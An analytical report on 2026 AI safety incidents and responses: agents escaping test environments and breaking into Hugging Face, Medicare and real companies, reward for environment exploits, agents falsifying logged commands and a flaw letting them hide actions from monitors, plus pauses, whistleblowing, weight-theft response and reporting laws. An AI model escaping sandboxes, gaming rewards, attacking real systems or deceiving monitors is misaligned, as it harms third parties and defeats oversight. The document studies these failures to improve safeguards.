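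OpenAI's training had also encouraged the behaviour. When the proper tools were missing or broken, agents in one training run increasingly looked for weaknesses in their environment, and this sometimes earned them a reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a program but broke in, copied the original and received full credit. As in 2019, the reward encouraged behaviour nobody wanted, but this time the cause was not a bug that a programmer could have found by rereading the code. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) as of security.

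Most of this account of OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their review, though they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

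### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests for AI developers, had provided the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, so each company had probably relied on the other to block the connection. Anyone at either company could have found the mistake in a minute by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment.

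The records contained many warnings. In four runs, the model wrote that its target appeared to be a real company but continued anyway. In another, a model published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In the sixth, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. Staff at Anthropic or Irregular could have caught any of these by monitoring the tests as they ran, but nobody noticed for about three months.

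Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations four days later, and published its account on 30 July. It has promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers, and is making the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for isolation, because a developer that shares responsibility can easily assume its partner has done the checking.

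Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models. This view is mostly fair, since the models had an open connection and believed they were in a simulation. It is harder to accept for the oldest model, which kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real.

In a similar accident at Meta, a model that was supposed to attack a fictitious company broke into a real one whose website had the same name. Meta said Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of Anthropic's incidents also began with a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Irregular or its clients could have prevented both mix-ups by looking up the invented names. Irregular says it has fixed the problems and is developing new standards for testing models safely.

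The break-ins by Google's models also happened in tests that Irregular ran. Google did not disclose them until a newspaper asked. If competing developers use the same supplier, a single mistake can affect all of them, so they are not independent safeguards against one another's mistakes. An early warning from any one client would have let the others check their own tests.

### A procedure for a dangerous run

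Suppose a developer wants to measure a new model's hacking skills with its usual filters turned off. The following procedure would suit this test, as well as a training run in which a model can execute commands.

1. Write down the worst thing the run could do to people outside the company, assuming that the model is more capable than anyone expects.
2. Have someone who did not build the environment, and who does not need the results, try to get out of it.
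3. For every shift, name a person who can stop the run without asking permission. Give everyone who sees the output a way to stop it too.
4. Monitor the run as it happens, using software that reads everything and people who respond to its alerts.
5. Decide beforehand which events will stop the run.
6. Decide beforehand what must be true before it restarts, and who will judge.

The evidence for writing down a test's worst outcome beforehand comes mostly from hindsight. Anthropic admits that a test made up entirely of fictional companies may appear to pose little risk. If someone had written "the model attacks a real company", the next question would have been how it could reach one. Testers should also ask what the model will do if its task is impossible, as many of OpenAI's tasks were.

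OpenAI now requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe, for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to the Russian news site The Insider (*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). Safety cases take staff time to write, and OpenAI concedes that they slow its releases, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Staff may also come to treat them as a formality and copy them from the previous test.

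Independent confirmation of isolation is the step with the best support. The simplest check, trying to open a website from inside the environment, takes almost no effort and would have exposed Irregular's mistake. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents used flaws that nobody there knew about. To find such flaws, a developer has to attack its own environment. OpenAI did this in September with teams of agents, which found unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

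Such an attack takes a lot of computing power and expert time, and it cannot prove that no way out remains. The developer also has to repeat it whenever the environment changes, because changes that look harmless individually can together create a gap.

**Someone should be able to stop the run.** The reversed reward is a simple argument for this, but OpenAI's decision of 27 June shows that having someone on call is not enough. Under OpenAI's new rule, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes after a severe alert to show that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to continue, unlike at NASA before Challenger's launch.

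The person in charge also needs a shutdown switch that works. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It has since built a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. The main drawback is false alarms. If they stop a run for an hour a day, the run loses about 4 per cent of its time. Managers have to accept that loss without complaint, or staff will become reluctant to use the switch.

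**Live monitoring.** OpenAI says that its current monitor, a model that reads the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that live monitoring works, because OpenAI developed the monitor further after the incident, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI also reports that a monitor caught another escape in September, which is stronger evidence.

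People reading a sample of the records would be a poor substitute. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained a break-in, so the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 1,000 is about

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

But software that reads the records can miss things too. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to have run, though always on a small scale. METR and Redwood later found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer therefore needs a second record that the agents cannot alter, such as a count of network traffic kept on separate equipment.

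Monitoring every run requires a lot of extra computing and someone on duty at night. Testers switch off filters because a blocked answer would hide what the model can do, but a monitor that doesn't block answers can run without spoiling the test. Anthropic's tests ran without the filters or the usual monitoring.

**Stop conditions.** OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. That hour is about as long as the malicious software from Anthropic's test was available to the public. Some events should therefore stop a run automatically, including any outside connection from an environment that should have none, any message between agents that should be isolated, and the loss of the monitor itself. OpenAI does part of this in its frontier research, where a failure of Control Room blocks all requests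 to the models until Control Room works again. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. Automatic stops will interrupt some harmless runs and leave some results incomplete.

When OpenAI restarted on 7 July, it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about but had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Before restarting after such an incident, a developer should be able to explain why the model behaved as it did, repeat the attack on its own environment, and get approval from someone who is not responsible for the schedule. In August OpenAI was still clarifying who could pause an activity after such an incident and who could approve its return, so this was probably unclear in July.

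Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better containment will not be enough as agents become more capable, and that developers also have to train models to stay within the limits of a task. In OpenAI's follow-up tests, models were sometimes over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Keeping these in place is an easy precaution for tests that do not require removing them.

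### The pauses of 2026

Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their most valuable work several times.

| Date | Developer | Trigger | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | OpenAI | Evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | The hacking test, then all work with the main model involved | Case by case |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Suspicious records from its own tests | All hacking tests, and later some riskier training | Training after several weeks |
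| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | The same attack | Some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned training run | Largest run on 28 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | Training and testing of its most capable models | 1 October |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | No incident, according to its chief executive | The first stage of training its next flagship model | January at the earliest |

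The companies' own managers made these decisions. In August OpenAI was under pressure both to proceed and to slow down. Its new model, Astra, was waiting for release, but members of Congress were questioning the company about Hugging Face, and Senator Bernie Sanders had asked it, Anthropic and Meta to stop developing new models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources to safety as well as pausing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

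OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions a temporary halt in training and changes to the organisation. Anthropic wrote in its post of 31 August that it had paused only the riskier environments used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

The September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days while it attacked its own defences and fixed the weaknesses it found. When training resumed, the models no longer had access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

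OpenAI's assurance was only that it had found no way out that was both easy for agents to use and invisible to its monitoring. A harder route, or one that its monitoring would detect, might still exist. METR and Redwood had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems the day before. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations make longer assessments inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

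Critics argue that these companies stopped only after they had done harm, and their case is strong for July and August. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym test four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and about eight weeks after its own staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of another attack by its agents, on the software site RubyGems, only when an outside group discovered it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth before safety. No court has tested these claims yet.

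Stopping after a public disaster is also weak evidence of a good culture, because almost any organisation would do it. NASA grounded the space shuttle for more than two and a half years after losing Challenger, but later lost Columbia for similar reasons.

OpenAI's response in September is better evidence that it had changed. In May its staff saw agents using the internet without permission, and the company paused nothing. In September its monitor caught a model doing much the same, and the company stopped its most valuable research the same day, apparently before any serious harm. However, by then state authorities were investigating OpenAI and Congress was watching it closely, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from its culture rather than from fear of the consequences. The new monitors and the 30-minute rule may matter more than either, if OpenAI keeps them when the attention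 fades.

Anthropic's decision in November looks the most like a precaution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved, and had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

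The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. The company could therefore afford a delay more easily than before, though it now had new shareholders who might object to one. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was not good enough by January. In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause, so that decision will depend largely on its management's judgement.

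All of these pauses were large and public. A developer with a good safety culture would also stop many runs for a few hours for alarms that turn out to be false. The number of those stops, and what happened to the people who ordered them, would be better evidence of its culture than another announcement after an accident.

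## Hearing warnings in time and responding to a leak

A false alarm may waste an hour of a developer's computing, but far more can be lost when a warning never gets past the person who noticed the problem. The American airline industry learned this on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

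### How pilots report near misses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so within four months the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

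The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the identity of people who report safety problems. Pilots, mechanics, controllers or anyone else can fill in a form about something that went wrong or nearly did. One strip of the form carries the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may use it to ask for more information, then stamp it with the date and send it back as a receipt. They keep no copy and delete anything else that could identify the people involved, so NASA cannot name the reporter later. However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

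The reporter's immunity is limited. The FAA may not use his report against him, but it can record the violation if it learns of it from someone else, such as a controller. It will not fine him or suspend his licence if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, provided that he had no other violation in the previous five years and sent his report within ten days. People who make honest mistakes therefore have good reason to report them quickly.

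NASA tells the FAA and others about urgent hazards as soon as it has removed the names from a report, and publishes regular findings for the whole industry. It cannot order changes to a confusing chart or procedure, so the FAA has to do that. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* counts more than two million reports since 1976, and the FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality in that time. Nobody can say how many accidents the reports have prevented, because aviation adopted many other safety measures in the same years.

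### An equivalent for AI developers

ASRS is hard to copy. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared how nine American industries report incidents. The railways had set up their own version of ASRS, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a system, since these companies compete fiercely and already avoid publishing technical details of their models. Some of aviation's other reporting programmes depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

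Staff at AI developers would need protection from their managers and from having their reports used as evidence in lawsuits against the company. They are more likely to fear these than a regulator, because they have no licence to suspend. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Removing names also protects people less when there are only about a dozen companies. If a report described agents escaping from a hacking test through a shared internal service, anyone in the industry could probably guess the company, and its own managers could guess the team. The report might also show an attacker how to get in.

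A reporting body could reduce both problems by sending the technical details only to developers with the same weakness, and publishing a general description after they had fixed it. It would need staff who understood the reports. It would also have to guard the reports well, because a collection of every developer's unfixed weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies.

Wei and Heim found that a single reporting system rarely both helps an industry learn and holds companies responsible, because people stop volunteering information once it can lead to a fine. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Companies could be required to report severe harm to a regulator, while employees, users and outside researchers could voluntarily report near misses to a body without the power to punish. Barkett and colleagues also want an anonymous, no-fault system modelled on ASRS. A developer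 can start one internally without waiting for a government, as long as the people who receive the reports do not work for the managers whose projects appear in them.

### What a count of near misses can show

Near misses are attractive to study because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. They also cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. The idea goes back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

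Critics object that small and large accidents often have different causes. BP's Texas City refinery had few injuries before it exploded, and an AI developer could stop losing laptops without making its hacking tests safer.

The count also depends on how willing staff are to report. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses in one year and staff report 20 per cent of them. The next year it has 60, but staff trust the system more and report half. The number of reports rises from 20 to 30, although the developer has become safer. A manager whose bonus depended on a low count would be tempted to discourage reporting.

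A developer should therefore use the reports to learn how things go wrong, not as a score. For each report, it can ask how many more protections would have had to fail before someone outside the company was harmed. An agent that reaches the internet from a supposedly isolated test may need only one more step to reach someone else's computers. OpenAI's staff saw this happen weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and one such report should have been given more weight than a hundred reports of lost laptops.

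### Objections that managers have to answer

An employee who thinks next week's release is dangerous needs an answer before the release, and a near-miss system will not provide one. Engineers warned NASA's contractor about Challenger's seals before the launch. But the presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the contractor's initial written advice against it.

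Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and refer them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. For example, an employee might write a page describing the hazard, the evidence and what would change his mind. The manager responsible would have to answer each point before going ahead. If the employee still disagreed, he could send both documents to the board's safety committee, which would have to reply by a fixed date.

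This takes time, and an employee could use it to obstruct every release he disliked. An objection should therefore stop work automatically only when the next step is irreversible, such as publishing weights. Lawyers may also worry that a written objection would be damaging evidence after an accident. Wei and Heim note that companies afraid of lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records. A board that wants to hear objections will have to overrule any legal advice to do the same.

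### The right to warn, in 2024 and now

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the terms.

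On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

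California has since turned part of this into law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee who made the report every month and report to their directors every quarter. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data-centre technician who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's new AI law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI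 Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

In the European Union, people who report violations of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. They can also go public in limited circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors as well as employees and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff can report anonymously and can go to any competent authority without telling the company first. But the policy gives employees no direct route to the board. The compliance team reviews a safety concern with specialists and decides whether to pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

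OpenAI has firmer procedures for complaints of misconduct, which includes fraud and intentional violations of its safety policies, than for other safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct complaints within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. The policy sets no such deadline for safety concerns and describes their review as not "a formal investigation". OpenAI also warns that some employees will remain dissatisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith. Such disagreement makes a written answer more important, since an employee who gets reasons can at least check them.

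The request about going public has made the least progress of the letter's four. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, including journalists, as misconduct. A developer has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks that would help an attacker, but the policy leaves an American employee with little protection if he publicises a danger that the authorities have ignored.

### When someone may be copying the weights

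Suppose an alarm at two in the morning shows far more data than usual leaving the machines that hold a frontier model. The developer should already have decided who is in charge and rehearsed the following steps.

1. **Stop the outflow.** The person on duty cuts all outgoing connections from every system that holds the weights, without waiting for proof of a theft. If 100 clusters can together send out 1.7 terabytes a day, a thief who uses all of it gets another 7 per cent of a one-terabyte model every hour. Customers lose service in the meantime. The machines should stay on, because evidence in their memory may disappear when they lose power.
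2. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy the records to storage that the intruder cannot reach and suspend automatic deletion. They discuss the incident by phone or through separate accounts, since he may be reading the company's email.
3. **Establish what left.** Investigators compare the outgoing traffic with the size of each weights file, allowing for compression, and search back through several months. They also check whether he took the code needed to run the model. If the records cannot rule out a complete copy, the developer should assume that one exists.
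4. **Replace credentials.** Staff cancel any login or key known to be stolen immediately. They replace the others together, including those held by suppliers, once they know how the intruder got in. Otherwise he may steal the new ones too.
5. **Notify the authorities.** In the United States this normally means the FBI as well as any regulator with a legal deadline. The first report can be incomplete. A government may recognise the thief's methods, and it can seize servers that the company can't touch.
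6. **Warn likely victims.** The model's abilities determine who they are. If it is good at finding software flaws, the developer should contact the makers of widely used software and the operators of important systems. Other developers may have the same weakness or use the same supplier.
7. **Decide whether to tell the public.** The developer sets a date for an announcement at the start, so that silence does not become the default.

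The steps overlap, and the lawyers should start checking deadlines during the first hour. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a broadly similar plan at OpenAI, in which monitoring software, employees or users can report an incident and a team then investigates and contains it.

The last step, announcing the theft, is the hardest to decide in advance. The thief may learn from an announcement that the developer has noticed the theft, and other attackers may learn of a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. But the developer will never think of every potential victim, and people who do not know about the theft cannot prepare. Managers also have an interest in delay. One solution would be to let only the board postpone the announcement, for a limited time and at the written request of the authorities.

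### Limiting the harm from a copy

A stolen model cannot be recalled, just as LLaMA could not be after it leaked. Even if a court orders a thief to delete his copy, nobody can confirm that he has no other, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore the order.

The developer can still make a stolen copy less useful or less dangerous. For a model with serious cyber skills, the best approach is probably to give defenders the same model and help them fix their software before the thief finds the flaws. For a model that can give dangerous help with biology, the developer can warn companies that make DNA to order, so that they screen orders more carefully. Both measures protect people even if nobody finds the thief.

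Restricting the copy's spread and use also helps. Sites that host models can block files that match the stolen weights, although someone who alters the weights slightly can defeat a simple comparison. Cloud companies can watch for the model on the machines they rent out. These measures work better against hobbyists and criminals than against a state with its own data centres. The developer also has to keep the thief from taking its next model.

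### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does theft without injury count? |
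|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Access to, tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No, unless catastrophic harm follows |
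| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not by itself |
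| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | Yes |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must report a theft of weights to California only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Such harm will almost never have happened by the day a developer discovers the theft. If someone uses the model to hurt people a year later, investigators may be unable to tell which model he used. A developer could therefore lose its best model to a foreign state without having to report the theft to California, although a report would be most useful before anyone got hurt.

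The first version of the RAISE Act covered theft or accidental release of weights if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final version, signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A theft that injures no one is therefore probably no longer covered. New York kept its reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's. The deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, so a developer that investigates slowly has more time to report.

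The European code is much better suited to a theft because it requires a report within five days, even if no one has been hurt. But it is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Its reports also go to officials, not the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

Research on data breaches suggests that the exact wording of reporting laws matters. Wei and Heim cite a study of American state laws that require companies to report stolen data. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. California could close the gap in its own law by requiring reports of any theft of a frontier model's complete weights, whether or not it causes death or injury. Such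 thefts should be rare enough that the extra reports would not overwhelm anyone.

None of these rules deals well with a model that does something alarming but causes no measurable harm. In September 2026 outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed this. OpenAI promised its own rules for reporting such behaviour and introduced them later that month.

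### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In an internal test, OpenAI had told the agent to research public spending on medicines. When another health agency's site blocked its access to some data, the agent tried the Medicare site and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found any sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

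OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing past tests and training runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for reports of security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released by the government, reports that nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September.

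| Period | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 days | OpenAI was "validating and investigating the facts" |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning was moving through the Australian government |

OpenAI's explanation for the second delay, quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, would be a better reason for sending an incomplete first report than for saying nothing for a month. The flaw remained open that whole month, and anyone else could have used it. A two-line message in August, followed by a phone call to someone senior, would have let the agency close the site while OpenAI continued to investigate.

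The government also had reasons to delay publicity. After its staff read that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents, the agency's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare unless both agreed to it. Secrecy for a few days was reasonable while staff searched for further damage. But the request shows that victims may also prefer silence, so private notification alone will not ensure that other organisations hear about a danger.

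OpenAI probably broke no rule by waiting. In October, it and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims of their agents, and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. SB 53 would not have required a report either, because nobody was killed or injured.

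In November the Australian government announced that it would make reporting compulsory and create an AI regulator, with legislation planned for 2027. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, similar to what the FAA offers pilots. A deadline that starts at discovery could have eliminated most of the 30 days when OpenAI knew about the break-in and said nothing. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had a record of the break-in but had not yet looked at it.

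## Judging a developer's culture and security from outside

Australia's health officials didn't know about the Medicare break-in until OpenAI told them. Customers, regulators and journalists also depend on developers for most of what they know about the companies' culture and security. They can read a company's policies and incident reports, see how many security staff it has if it publishes the number, notice when safety researchers leave, and compare its promises with what it did. But they can't see how managers responded to the last objection to a release, how many exceptions to the security rules are in force, or whether staff report near misses. They would need access to minutes, logs and employees to find out.

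Most public signs are ambiguous. A company that reports many incidents may be careless or unusually honest. A researcher who resigns may have lost faith in the company or received a better offer, so resignations are stronger evidence when several members of one team leave and give the same reason. Broken or weakened promises are easier to interpret, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one.

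### Scores for published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups that cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment, and commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

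Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. Most companies could have scored much higher without new ideas, since copying the best existing answer to every criterion would have earned 54 per cent.

Three of the criteria concern culture. The first is a commitment from the company's leaders. The second is protection of staff who speak up, on which Anthropic and G42 scored highest, with 90 per cent. The third, risk culture, had some of the lowest scores, with eight of the twelve companies getting 10 per cent or less. The chip-maker NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, with 75 per cent, because its framework describes building risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50 per cent for mandatory security training, and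 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, got 50 per cent for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

These scores are based on documents, and nobody checked whether NVIDIA holds the drills. Training records are weak evidence of safety in any case. A company's conduct can also differ greatly from what it writes. xAI's framework also scored 75 per cent for protecting staff who speak up, yet the company released its Grok 4 model without the test results it had promised to share. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that write well and underrate those that do more than they publish. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

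California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises, and a low score may partly reflect their advice.

Comparing two versions of one company's framework is more informative than comparing companies. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, xAI had changed this to say that it "may" do so, and had removed a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. But when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it published long explanations that outsiders could examine and dispute.

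### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, tries to grade companies on what they do as well as what they write. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute's staff collected public evidence and companies' answers to a survey. The evidence covered nine companies and 37 indicators, from whistleblower policies to the results of safety tests. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute published the average grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

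The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In governance and accountability, the area closest to culture, Anthropic had the best grade, a B, and four companies failed.

The letters suggest more precision than seven opinions can provide. Anthropic's score was 2.66, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports, and a B− normally starts at 2.7. If one expert had marked Anthropic a step higher in every area, which is worth 0.3 points, the average would have risen to

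2.66 + 0.3 / 7 ≈ 2.70,

and the company would probably have had its B−. The panel isn't neutral either, since at least two of its members lead groups that campaign on AI policy.

The index also went out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about six weeks before Hugging Face announced that agents had broken into its systems. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its wide range of tests and work with outside testers. They had no way of knowing that OpenAI's agents had already been probing Hugging Face for weeks by then.

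Companies have objected that the index misses much of what they do. Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025, after an earlier edition, that its safety work went well beyond what such ratings captured. This objection may well be right, and it applies to any rating based on public evidence. A company can address it by publishing more or by letting outsiders check its work.

### What an auditor could see

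In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* a system in which outside experts with access to confidential material would check developers' claims and practices. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
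|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, through the connection customers use; some documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, internal messages about safety, any employee | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
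| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

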